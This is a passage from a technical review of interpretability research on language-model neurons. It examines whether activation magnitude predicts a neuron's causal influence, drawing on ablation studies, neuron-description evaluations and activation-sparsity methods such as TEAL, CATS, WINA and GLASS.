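| Zero | 48.0% |
| Value on random characters | 27.0% |
| Value on random tokens | 26.1% |
| Value on generated text | 17.9% |

The results for the three constants differ by about three points, while the resampled values lose at least 20 points more. OPT 1.3B showed a similar gap between constants and resampling. In an image model, the results for the three constants did not differ significantly.

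The constants agreed closely because most of the neurons had activations spread evenly around zero, so their average, their most common value and zero nearly coincided. A minority had their peak elsewhere, and some had two peaks. The choice of reference matters for these neurons, but a random half of all neurons contains few of them.

The result is also weak evidence about MLP neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues studied units inside the attention blocks and left out MLP neurons because an activation function that favours positive values makes them harder to analyse. A ReLU neuron that is ever active has an average above zero, so mean and zero ablation of it always differ at least slightly.

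Li and Janson go a step further in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and let the model's behaviour determine the constant. For a component A, they look for the value a* that does the least damage over a set of inputs:

a* = the constant a that minimizes the average of L(output with A set to a, original output)

Here L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original model's output. In practice, gradient descent starts from the component's average and improves on it.

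They separate the damage into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component's value carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or combine signals that never occur together. A constant contains no information about the input, so every constant deletes the same amount, and any damage beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing. The same holds for resampling from unrelated inputs, because its expected damage is an average over many constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

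If the constant stays close to the component's actual values, one can say roughly where a* lies for a single neuron. Since the damage is zero when a equals m and grows on both sides, it is approximately ½ κ (a − m)², where κ is the output's sensitivity on that input. The best constant is then the average of m weighted by κ:

a* ≈ (sum of κ m over inputs) / (sum of κ over inputs)

If the output is equally sensitive to the neuron on every input, a* is the ordinary mean. But if a neuron is at 0 on 90% of inputs and at 1 on the other 10%, and the output is nine times as sensitive to it on the active inputs, the mean is 0.1 and a* is 0.5. An activation of 0.1 would then be average compared with the mean but low compared with a*.

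Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. On their account, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value, and the rest came from the missing information.

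The three ablation methods also ranked the components differently. Their rankings were checked against a method that replaces each component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names, which changes only the relevant information. The rank correlation with this check was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

These figures may not apply to single neurons. A whole block can add a large vector that is much the same on every input, and deleting it is a drastic change. One neuron's fixed part is much smaller, so zeroing it should cause less spoofing, although zeroing thousands of neurons together could bring the problem back. Optimal ablation also doesn't define what counts as low on a single input. The constant that does the least damage there is the neuron's current activation, whatever its value, so the method is only informative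 over a set of inputs.

Li and Subramani zero-ablated groups of influential MLP neurons in five models on six tasks, then repeated the experiment with mean ablation because they regard zero as an arbitrary value for the model. For the mean, they averaged each neuron's activation at each token position over altered prompts with a different correct answer. They chose the neurons using two gradient-based scores, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept those that scored in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples.

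The change of reference made little difference to their conclusions. They took the accuracy the model lost, subtracted the loss from ablating a random set of the same size, and divided the result by the model's original accuracy. With EAP-IG, this measure averaged 0.49 under both ablations. With RelP, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.45, and the drop was largest in the two Llama 3.2 models, from 0.48 to 0.39 and from 0.49 to 0.36. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.86 for EAP-IG and 0.80 for RelP.

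The selected neurons were also somewhat more specific to their task under mean ablation. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 36.1 points more than ablating another task's neurons, compared with 29.4 points under zero ablation. One likely reason is that the activation of a neuron selected for another task hardly varies on the current task, so replacing it with its average on that task changes little.

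Li and Subramani's test is reassuring for researchers who have already found a set of influential neurons, but it doesn't show what happens to neurons like P in the table above. Both scores multiply a gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on the original and the altered prompt, so the selection already used a reference other than zero. These scores can identify a neuron that was near zero on the original prompt and active on the altered one, which a ranking by activation would have missed.

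### Twenty-eight neurons in Qwen3-1.7B

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) contains an experiment that seems to favour difference from a reference over size. The researchers wanted to pick training text that resembles a given task, and they judged resemblance by which neurons respond most strongly. To find out whether those neurons mattered, they switched off 28 of them in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 28 layers, and measured its average accuracy on six benchmarks. They chose the 28 in three ways:

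| How the 28 neurons were chosen | Average accuracy | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ablation | 60.6% | |
| At random, one per layer | 60.5% | −0.1 |
| Highest average score | 60.3% | −0.3 |
| Largest difference in average score between task examples and random inputs | 42.8% | −17.8 |

The task examples came from HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. The researchers used 10,000 of them and 10,000 random inputs. (The table in the paper gives the number of neurons as 25, while the description of the experiment gives 28.)

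What the score measures limits what the result can show. For a neuron with up-projection weights a, it is

score = |h · a|

or the absolute output of the up-projection. The paper derives it as the change in the up-projection's output when one deletes the neuron, which is correct, but the MLP layer still has to multiply that output by the gate and then by the value vector. A neuron with an up-projection of 6 and a closed gate gets a score of 6 and adds nothing to the residual stream. The neurons with the highest average scores may have been harmless to remove because their gates were mostly closed or their value vectors short. The experiment therefore shows that a high average up-projection is a poor sign of influence, which is weaker than showing the same for a high average activation.

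The neurons in both selections were set to zero, which removes any constant contribution as well as the varying part. The high-average neurons therefore can't have seemed unimportant because the ablation left an influential constant contribution in place. Removing a large constant contribution can be very harmful, as it is with massive activations, so these 28 neurons probably contributed little, whether constant or varying.

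It is less clear why the other 28 mattered so much. The researchers regard them as more sensitive to the task, but losing neurons that served HellaSwag in particular should have hurt HellaSwag most. Accuracy fell by 14.0 points on HellaSwag and from 36.3% to 2.0% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. A loss this broad looks more like general damage, and the comparison with random inputs may have picked out a few neurons that the model needs for almost any text. The description also leaves open whether a neuron could be selected for being less active on HellaSwag than on other inputs, which would have been the more interesting case here.

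Two other results in the paper support size as a proxy for causal influence. Zeroing the 20 neurons per layer with the highest scores, 560 in total, lowered average accuracy by 23.5 points, while zeroing 560 random neurons lowered it by 0.2. The researchers also ranked the neurons within each layer, divided the ranking into 122 groups of 50 and zeroed the same group in every layer at once. Over 500 samples, a group's average score had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in loss. Zeroing the top group changed the loss 159 times as much as zeroing a group from the middle of the ranking.

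These findings are compatible with the small effect of the 28 high-average neurons if influence varies widely within the top group. The 28 neurons with the largest differences did about three quarters as much damage as all 560. A ranking by size can therefore place most of the important neurons near the top but still rank unimportant ones above them.

### One neuron across many inputs

So far we have compared different neurons on one input. We can also compare one neuron across inputs to find where it has most of its effect. The unit of activation and the length of the value vector don't change between inputs, so activation should be a better proxy here.

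Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies images. Its neurons are channels, each of which produces a grid of activations covering the image, and they summarized each grid by its mean. They zero-ablated all the channels one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For channel k and image x, the effect was

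I_k(x) = ½ (change in accuracy − change in loss)

with each change expressed as a fraction of the network's total accuracy or loss. They then sorted the images by the channel's activation, from highest to lowest, and calculated what share of the summed absolute effect came from the top of the list. If every image counted equally, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the effect.

| Images with the highest activation | Share of effect, all channels | First layer | Last stage |
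| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that the highest activations are responsible for a very small part of what a neuron does, but their figures also show that activation is informative. The top 15 images account for little of the total effect because there are so few of them. Their average effect was 8.6 times that of a typical image and about 19 times that of an image from the lower half.

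In fact, the shares are close to what one would expect if a channel's effect were strictly proportional to its activation. Suppose activations follow an exponential distribution, in which high values become steadily rarer. The top fraction β of inputs then accounts for a share of

β (1 − ln β)

of the total. This comes to 0.27% for the top 0.03% of images, 1.4% for the top 0.2%, 9.8% for the top 2% and 33% for the top 10%. The match doesn't prove that the channels behave this way, and for the top half the formula gives 85% instead of 77.5%. But the measurements are no evidence against the proxy across inputs. They are evidence against ignoring moderate activations, which are individually weaker but far more common.

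Using zero as the reference also gives more weight to high activations, because zero ablation changes a neuron's activation most where it is most active. In the same exponential model, the half of the inputs with the lowest activations accounts for 15% of the total effect under zero ablation, but 47% under mean ablation, nearly as much as the other half.

These measurements come from an image classifier, not a language model. MLP neurons in a language model could concentrate their effect on fewer inputs, because many of them are close to zero on most tokens, or spread it over more inputs if later layers respond most to moderate values. The proportional model gives a rough idea of the scale. Geva and colleagues described each neuron by its top 25 prefixes out of roughly 100 million. If activations were exponentially distributed, those 25 would account for about 0.0004% of the neuron's total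 effect. If the neuron were active on only 1% of the prefixes, they would account for 0.03%.

### Descriptions written from the top activations

Some neurons respond to different things at different levels of activation, so a label based on the highest activations can mislead when those account for only a small share of the neuron's effect. One channel in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on its top images would mention only the snow, and someone who saw a moderate activation on a picture of a dog might mistake it for noise. Another channel responds to birds at every level, but the kind of bird varies with the level.

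Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its full range of activations. The description of the snow channel begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. They report that replacing a channel's real activation with the one predicted from such a description preserves the network's behaviour better than using earlier kinds of description, with scores more than three times as high.

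In the largest early effort to describe neurons in language models, Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on the text that activated each neuron most strongly. They scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the descriptions predict when a neuron activates and whether they predict its causal effects.

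For the first test, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the best scores. The neurons activated on only 64% of the words and phrases that matched their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that activated them matched the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The original score misses such errors because random excerpts seldom contain the relevant words. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to both "2000" and "2001", five random excerpts will almost never include "2001".

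This test also depends on a reference level. Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. GPT-2 XL uses GELU, which can output small negative values, so this rule counts a neuron at 0.001 as active and the same neuron at −0.17 as inactive. Yet at −0.17 the neuron adds a vector 170 times as long to the layer's output. Some of the mismatches may come from tiny positive values.

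The causal test used pairs of prompts. A model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. Huang and colleagues reran this prompt, but gave a set of neurons their activations from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. For each concept, the researchers ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions of them fitted the concept, then swapped the activations of increasing shares of the neurons.

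Neurons chosen by their descriptions did better than neurons chosen at random on numbers, but about the same on the other tasks. A third method did far better on every task. It chose neurons whose activation was high on words that expressed the concept and low on the other words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

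Activation was therefore useful for predicting causal effects when the researchers compared it between relevant and irrelevant words. This comparison had an advantage over the descriptions because it used words from the test prompts. It is also almost guaranteed to suit a swapping experiment, since swapping a neuron that is equally active on both prompts changes nothing. A description could still have identified the same neurons if it had captured what makes them vary, but in most cases it did not.

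Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way, and even the better selections contained hundreds of neurons. Ahmad and colleagues' result for a single Llama neuron in a true-or-false experiment doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the margin between two answers can shrink by half without the answer changing.

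## Switching off many weakly active neurons together

Changing one neuron seldom changes a model's answer, but each layer has thousands of neurons. The joint claim is that zeroing all the weakly active ones together leaves the output nearly the same. Whether that is true depends on how their small sub-updates add up.

### How small vectors add up

Suppose 3,000 neurons each add a vector of length 0.01 to the residual stream. If the vectors all point the same way, their sum has a length of 30. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the sum has a length of about 0.55, which is 0.01 times the square root of 3,000. For n vectors of length a with an average cosine of c between pairs,

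length of the sum = a √(n + n(n − 1)c)

If the 3,000 vectors tend even slightly to point the same way (c = 0.01), their sum has a length of 3.05, more than five times the length for unrelated directions.

In the models that Geva and colleagues studied, the ten longest sub-updates typically made up only about 5% of a layer's summed length. If that sum is scaled to 100, the ten have an average length of 0.5 and the other 4,086 have an average length of 0.023. If all directions are unrelated and the lengths within each group are equal, the ten sum to a vector of length 1.6 and the rest to one of length 1.5, so the weak neurons together matter about as much as the ten strongest. If the weak ones instead had an average cosine of 0.01 with one another, their sum would have length 9.6, six times that of the ten. The 5% figure can't show which case is closer to the truth because it is based only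 on length.

The neurons' effects on a logit can also cancel or accumulate, and finding out which requires zeroing the neurons together and running the model.

### Sparse activation

Engineers run this experiment to speed up text generation. When a model generates text for one user, moving weights from memory to the processor takes most of the time. The processor needs a neuron's value vector only if the neuron's activation isn't zero, so skipping inactive neurons saves time. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) estimates that skipping half the weights could at best halve the time spent on matrix products.

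*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues, 2024) reports generation up to 1.8 times as fast at that level.

In models with ReLU, skipping neurons whose activation is exactly zero introduces no error. According to Liu and colleagues, around 95% of activations in the MLP layers of such models are exactly zero. An earlier method, DejaVu, trained a small network to predict which neurons would be nonzero and doubled the speed of OPT-175B.

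GELU and SiLU produce almost no exact zeros, so skipping neurons to save computation means zeroing some that do contribute something, in every layer and at every token. This zero-ablates thousands of neurons at once, so it directly tests whether weakly active neurons have little influence even when combined.

The need for speed also limits which quantities a method can use to rank neurons. Computing a gated layer's activations already uses two thirds of its weights, so many methods apply their cutoff to a quantity available earlier.

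### A ReLU model against two newer ones

In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) zeroed the neurons with the smallest outputs in three models and measured accuracy on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, lost less than 5% of its accuracy with over 60% of its neurons zeroed. Llama-3-8B, which has gated layers with SiLU, and Phi-2, which has ungated layers with GELU, both lost a great deal of accuracy with under 20% zeroed.

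The OPT result is weaker support for the joint claim than it seems. If about 95% of the activations in OPT's MLP layers are zero, then zeroing the smallest 60% changes nothing in those layers. The experiment also switched off whole attention heads, which may account for the small loss. Only the experiments on the two newer models test the effect of switching off neurons that are weakly active rather than inactive.

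Song and colleagues then compared several scores for choosing neurons. Let d be the slope of the output with respect to a neuron's activation m. The output here is the log probability of the next generated token. The scores were:

- the magnitude |m|, which is the activation proxy;
- the gradient d;
- gradient × activation, m·d, with its sign;
- SNIP, the absolute value |m·d|, and Fisher information, its square, which both give the same ranking;
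- integrated gradients, which multiplies m by the average slope as the activation rises from zero to m, and needs 50 or more steps to be accurate;
- a corrected version of m·d, which Song and colleagues propose.

They tested the scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured BLEU, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer. With all neurons on, Phi-2 scored 33.9 and Llama-3-8B 26.5. The column headings give the share of neurons left on.

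| Score | Phi-2, 90% | 80% | 50% | Llama-3-8B, 90% | 80% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | 24.0 | 24.5 | 25.3 | 15.0 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Gradient | 8.9 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| SNIP/Fisher | 24.8 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.7 | 25.2 | 23.4 | – | – | – |
| Gradient × activation | 31.4 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 20.7 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Corrected | 36.7 | 32.2 | 29.6 | 29.3 | 27.8 | 24.5 |

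With neurons ranked by magnitude, Phi-2 lost about ten points once the lowest tenth were off. Its score then stayed flat until half were off, and Llama-3-8B's score recovered slightly as the share of neurons left on fell from 90% to 80%. If the harm came from many small contributions adding up, it should grow with every step, since each step removes larger activations than the last. The early drop may be due more to how BLEU works. In an example from the paper's appendix, the score for an answer about eating watermelon seeds fell from 6.7 to 1.7 with a tenth of the neurons off, although the answer was still fluent and truthful.

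### Removing neurons that oppose the output

Song and colleagues conclude that gradient-based scores are better than magnitude, but for the uncorrected scores, their table supports this only when few neurons are switched off. With 20% switched off, gradient × activation was no better than magnitude on Phi-2 and much worse on Llama-3-8B.

The sign explains part of this pattern. To first order, zeroing a neuron changes the output by −m·d, so removing the neurons with the lowest signed scores raises the log probability of the next token the most. These neurons are influential and lower that token's probability when active. Removing a few of them can help, but the first-order estimates no longer hold when thousands are removed at once, because each estimate was calculated with all the other neurons still on.

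With the corrected neuron scores, both models did better with a tenth of their neurons off than with all of them on. Song and colleagues attribute this to keeping the sign, which lets the method discard neurons with a negative contribution. Removing only irrelevant neurons would leave the models' answers, and therefore their results, unchanged. Better results mean that the models wrote different answers, so they can't be evidence that the output was preserved. The neuron scores also depend on the token that the model is about to generate, not on the reference answer. Removing low-scoring neurons strengthens the model's preference for that token, which helps only when the model already favours a good answer.

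An earlier version of the work, *Achieving Sparse Activation in Small Language Models* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing preservation because it used the full model's own answers as the reference, so the full model scored nearly 100%. OPT-6.7B needed less than 40% of its neurons to reach its maximum score, while Phi-2 and MobiLlama-0.5B needed almost all of theirs. Gradient × activation and integrated gradients again generally did better than magnitude on Phi-2, so their advantage can't come entirely from moving the model towards better answers than its own.

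### The correction for dependence between layers

Zeroing neurons in one layer changes the activations and slopes in later layers. A ranking calculated before any removal can therefore be wrong by the time it is used. Recalculating it after each layer would take many passes, so Song and colleagues add an estimate of the error to each neuron's score:

corrected score = m_i d_i + ½ |m_i| D, where D = √(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²)

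D is the same for every neuron in a layer, so ranking neurons by the added term alone is the same as ranking them by magnitude. The added term also tends to be much larger than the first term. A layer of Phi-2 has 10,240 neurons, so if their slopes are similar in size, each is about D/100. The first term is then about a fiftieth of the second, and the corrected ranking should be almost the same as ranking by |m|. A neuron can have a negative corrected score only if its slope is larger than D/2 in size, which is possible for at most three neurons in a layer.

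This is hard to reconcile with the results. When Song and colleagues masked only the MLP layers of Phi-2 and kept 80% of the neurons, choosing neurons by magnitude gave a result of 24.3, and choosing them by the corrected score gave 37.5. Perhaps a few neurons have far steeper slopes than the rest, or the experiments differed from the printed formula in a way the paper doesn't describe. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison is weak evidence that magnitude is a bad guide.

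The derivation has a related weakness. The proof in the appendix to *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* assumes that removing a neuron leaves the slopes in its own layer unchanged. Under that assumption, the quantity being limited is exactly |m_i d_i|. The proof then replaces this with the upper limit |m_i| D, which keeps the neuron's magnitude but drops its own slope.

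### Thresholds that gated models tolerate

Other researchers report that gated models work well with half of their activations set to zero and no retraining. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CATS*, apply a cutoff to the absolute value of the gate, |SiLU(W_gate h)|. They run 500 text samples through the model and choose a separate cutoff for each MLP layer, so that a chosen share of the gates falls below it. At each token, the neurons below the cutoff are off. The table shows accuracy on PIQA and the average over eight benchmarks:

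| Share of MLP neurons off | Mistral-7B, PIQA | Average | Llama-2-7B, PIQA | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80.7% | 69.9% | 78.1% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 80.1% | 68.9% | 76.9% | 64.3% |
| 70% | 80.0% | 67.1% | 75.8% | 61.4% |
| 90% | 60.0% | 43.7% | 66.3% | 47.6% |

Replacing SiLU with ReLU reduced the averages to 32.3% and 35.3%. ReLU removes every negative gate value, including sizeable ones, but keeps tiny positive ones. It also changes the positive values.

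TEAL, a method by Liu and colleagues, applies a cutoff to the input of every weight matrix in the model, including those in the attention blocks. Only the input to W_down consists of neuron activations in the full sense (m). The inputs to the gate and up-projection matrices are coordinates of the normalized residual stream. Each matrix has its own cutoff, and Liu and colleagues use a search to set how much of each input to remove while changing the block's output as little as possible.

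Setting 50% of the inputs to zero across the model raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity on WikiText from 5.87 to 6.67 and lowered its average score on six benchmarks from 68.1 to 63.4. At 65%, its average score dropped to 52.6. Llama-3-70B's average score fell less at 50%, from 80.4 to 78.3. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models tolerate more sparsity in their MLP layers.

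Neuron activations were the easiest of these inputs to remove. In every block of Llama-3-70B, the search assigned more zeros to the inputs to W_down than to those of the other two MLP matrices. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the values are distributed. Inputs to the MLP layer roughly follow a bell curve, while activations roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails.

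One can work out how much a cutoff removes from such a distribution. If the activations follow it exactly, the smallest share p of them holds

1 − (1 − p)(1 + t + t²/2), with t = −ln(1 − p)

of the sum of squares. That is 3% for the smallest half, 12% for the smallest 70% and 40% for the smallest 90%. If the value vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, these are also the shares of the layer's squared output that go missing. For a bell curve, the smallest half would hold 7%. The calculation fits the tolerance for zeroing half of the activations and the collapse near 90%, although CATS ranks gates instead of activations. It also suggests that the weak sub-updates in these models don't line up strongly, since otherwise removing half of them would do more damage.

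### Adding the length of the value vector

Liu and colleagues concede that a small activation could have a large effect if the weights it multiplies are large, but they found ranking by size effective in practice. The method in *WINA*, which multiplies each value by the length of its weight column, shows how much is lost by ignoring the weights. The table gives its results and those of TEAL on Llama-3-8B:

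| Share set to zero | TEAL, PIQA | WINA, PIQA | TEAL, eight tasks | WINA, eight tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 25% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| 40% | 79.0% | 79.9% | 71.6% | 72.4% |
| 50% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 70.0% | 71.1% |
| 65% | 73.3% | 74.7% | 62.0% | 65.6% |

Including weight length in the ranking makes little difference when up to 50% of neurons are switched off. It matters more at 65%, where the cutoff removes larger activations, but it still accounts for only part of WINA's gain over TEAL. WINA also rotates the weights beforehand. With 65% switched off, TEAL reached 63.5% on the rotated model, 2.1 points below WINA, and that difference comes from the ranking.

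The proof that this ranking is optimal requires the weight columns to be orthogonal, but the value vectors of an MLP layer can't all be orthogonal to one another.

The size of WINA's advantage also depends on how TEAL is run. According to *RoShift* (2026), the WINA experiments replaced TEAL's fixed cutoffs with a fixed number of values to keep at each token. A fixed cutoff lets the number of active neurons vary, so a token that strongly activates many neurons keeps more of them. *TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) combines the two approaches by letting the number vary within limits, and it keeps more neurons in sensitive blocks. It reports better results than TEAL and WINA on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, mostly at high sparsity. Sensitivity doesn't simply rise or fall with depth, as *WiSparse* notes, so a cutoff that is safe in one block may be too high in the next.

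Some recent methods do not select individual neurons. According to *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (2026), LaRoSA ranks the entries of a rotated vector, each of which mixes many of the original coordinates. Its success therefore provides little evidence about individual neurons.

### Why the results disagree

The two sets of findings conflict most clearly on PIQA. Song and colleagues report a large loss for Llama-3-8B with under 20% of its neurons switched off, while the same model lost 2.5 points when TEAL set half of the inputs to zero. Neither the model nor the benchmark can explain the difference.

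The choice of which number to rank neurons by can't explain the difference in results either. Song and colleagues rank neurons by the output of the activation function, which in a gated layer seems to mean the gate alone. This is a worse choice than m because it ignores the up-projection. Liu and colleagues found that masking the up-projection by the size of the gate caused larger errors than zeroing small inputs. But CATS also ranks by the gate, and Mistral-7B lost less than one point on PIQA with 70% of its neurons switched off.

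Percentages from different papers can also refer to different things. CATS leaves the attention blocks and the gate matrix alone, so skipping 25% of Llama-2-7B's weights requires turning off 56% of its MLP neurons, and skipping 40% requires turning off 90%. At 40%, perplexity rises from 5.1 to 43.8 with CATS but stays at 5.2 with TEAL, which spreads the zeros over all matrices. Song and colleagues remove whole attention heads, which is a much coarser intervention because Phi-2 has only 32 per layer. This probably explains some of the damage but not all of it, since Phi-2 also lost almost ten BLEU points when they masked 20% of its MLP neurons and nothing else.

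How the first tokens are treated could matter more. Liu and colleagues found that zeroing values at the start of a text does unusually severe damage, which they link to the heavy attention those tokens receive, so they left the first half of each text intact when measuring perplexity. Song and colleagues calculate masks separately for each forward pass, but don't say whether a prompt's tokens share one mask or whether any are exempt. A shared mask would switch off neurons that are weak at one token and strong at another.

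The type of task clearly matters for the other benchmarks. In the WINA experiments, Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, lost very different amounts when TEAL set half of the inputs to zero:

| Benchmark | All inputs | Half set to zero | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (average) | 74.4% | 72.7% | 1.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.1% | 73.5% | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 90.2% | 86.1% | 4.1 |
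| HumanEval (programming) | 50.6% | 41.5% | 9.2 |

Song and colleagues chose tasks that require the model to write a solution, because an early mistake can then spoil everything that follows. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to rank a few given answers. But in their test on MNLI, where the model only decides whether one sentence follows from another, turning off the most weakly active tenth of Qwen2.5-7B's neurons still lowered accuracy from 77% to 57%.

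On balance, the threshold experiments are more convincing. Several groups found small losses at 40% to 50% sparsity in various gated models, and the losses grew steadily with sparsity, as one would expect. Song and colleagues showed that magnitude-based removal can fail badly under some procedures, but they did not show that weak activations cause the failure.

### GLASS: average activation against estimated effect on the loss

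*GLASS* (Sattarifard, Lavasani and colleagues, 2025) compares activation with a loss-based score more directly. After the model has read the prompt, its methods choose half of the neurons in each MLP layer and use the same half for the whole answer, so a phone can keep that half in fast memory. The baseline, GRIFFIN, keeps the neurons that were most active on the prompt, which is unreliable if the prompt is short.

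GLASS combines each neuron's rank on the prompt with a general rank, which is computed on text the model writes from an empty prompt. For the general rank, A-GLASS averages the neuron's absolute activation over this text, after dividing by the length of the layer's activation vector at each token. I-GLASS instead averages |m·d|, where d is now the slope of the loss. Both versions share half of the final score, so any difference between them understates the difference between the two measures.

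The test used 3,602 short instructions that call for long answers. Sattarifard and colleagues measured how far the sparse model's next-token probabilities were from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The table shows five of the ten models:

| Model | GRIFFIN | A-GLASS | I-GLASS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.943 | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.877 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
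| Gemma 7B | 0.645 | 0.600 | 0.566 |
| Phi 3 14B | 0.676 | 0.693 | 0.619 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 1.998 | 1.484 | 1.568 |

I-GLASS came closer to the full model in eight of the ten models, but often by a small margin. The exceptions were the two Gemma 3n models, which are trained so that smaller models can be extracted from them. The text used for the general rank mattered more than the choice of score. A-GLASS had a divergence of 0.775 on Llama 3 8B and 0.702 on Gemma 7B when the general rank came from Wikipedia text instead of the model's own.

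Average activation is therefore a reasonable substitute for the loss-based score when choosing half of a layer's neurons. This may be because the gradient helps most to distinguish neurons with similar activations, while choosing half a layer depends mainly on larger differences. Averaging also removes information, since a gradient that is large on one token and near zero on the next has only a moderate average.

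### From a preserved score to a single neuron

A model's output can change a lot with little effect on its benchmark accuracy. On ten benchmarks of classification and short answers, I-GLASS and GRIFFIN scored nearly the same, even though they diverged from the full model by clearly different amounts on long answers. For Llama 2 7B, their scores were identical to the last digit on all ten benchmarks, which two different sets of neurons would be unlikely to produce, so those scores may not be informative. A divergence of 0.74, as for Llama 3 8B, means roughly that the sparse model typically gives the full model's tokens about half their original probability. The top answer can stay the same despite such a change, especially when there are only two options.

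Accuracy can also stay the same because new correct answers offset new errors. With 40% of the inputs set to zero, Phi-4 scored 53.0% on HumanEval under WINA, compared with 50.6% for the full model. It must have solved some problems that it previously failed, so zeroing had changed its output. Comparing the sparse model's probabilities with the full model's tests the joint claim more directly. Sattarifard and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B with only 10% of the MLP neurons off. The divergence was 0.05 with A-GLASS and 0.08 with GRIFFIN, so the claim holds fairly well at that level.

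Removing a group of neurons can leave the model's output probabilities unchanged even if removing just one neuron would change the probabilities. Suppose two neurons change a logit by +0.5 and −0.5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, while removing either one changes it. Yu and Ananiadou's scores for Llama-7B suggest that such cancellation is common. A ranking can therefore do well by selecting similar numbers of neurons that raise and lower a logit, even if each of those neurons has an effect.

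Damage from removing half of a layer is also hard to interpret. It might come from thousands of tiny effects with the same sign, a few neurons with long value vectors, or a later layer that responds abruptly to the combined change. Telling these apart would require restoring the neurons in groups.

It is also hard to judge the neurons that stay on. A 50% cutoff can separate the stronger half from the weaker half well even if the order within the stronger half is wrong, and the ranking claim depends on that order. The cutoff also applies to one token at a time, so a neuron that falls below it isn't necessarily dispensable for other tokens. Song and colleagues mapped the inactive neurons in Phi-2 for the words "You", "will" and "grow", and found a different pattern for each word.

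## Measures that use gradients or interventions instead of activation alone

In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) objected to measuring a hidden unit's importance by its activation or by activation times gradient, as many papers had done. They argued that activation is a poor guide to importance. A ReLU unit, for instance, has a positive activation whether it raises or lowers the output.

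In "How Important Is a Neuron?", Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed a measure called conductance and compared it with several others on Inception, an image classifier with 5,484 filters. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten filters ranked highest by each measure, one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the predicted label dropped. The drops had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient × activation, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with activation.

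Activation was therefore almost useless for identifying which of the ten most active filters mattered most. The correlation of 0.07 comes from a limited test, because the activation sample included no weakly active filters. Ten filters from the top of a ranking may have similar activations, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. Dhamdhere and colleagues also warn that switching off one filter at a time favours gradient × activation, since both measure a local change.

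### Gradient × activation and attribution patching

A backward pass works from the output back through the model and gives the slope d of the output F with respect to every activation at once. Gradient × activation is

score = m · d

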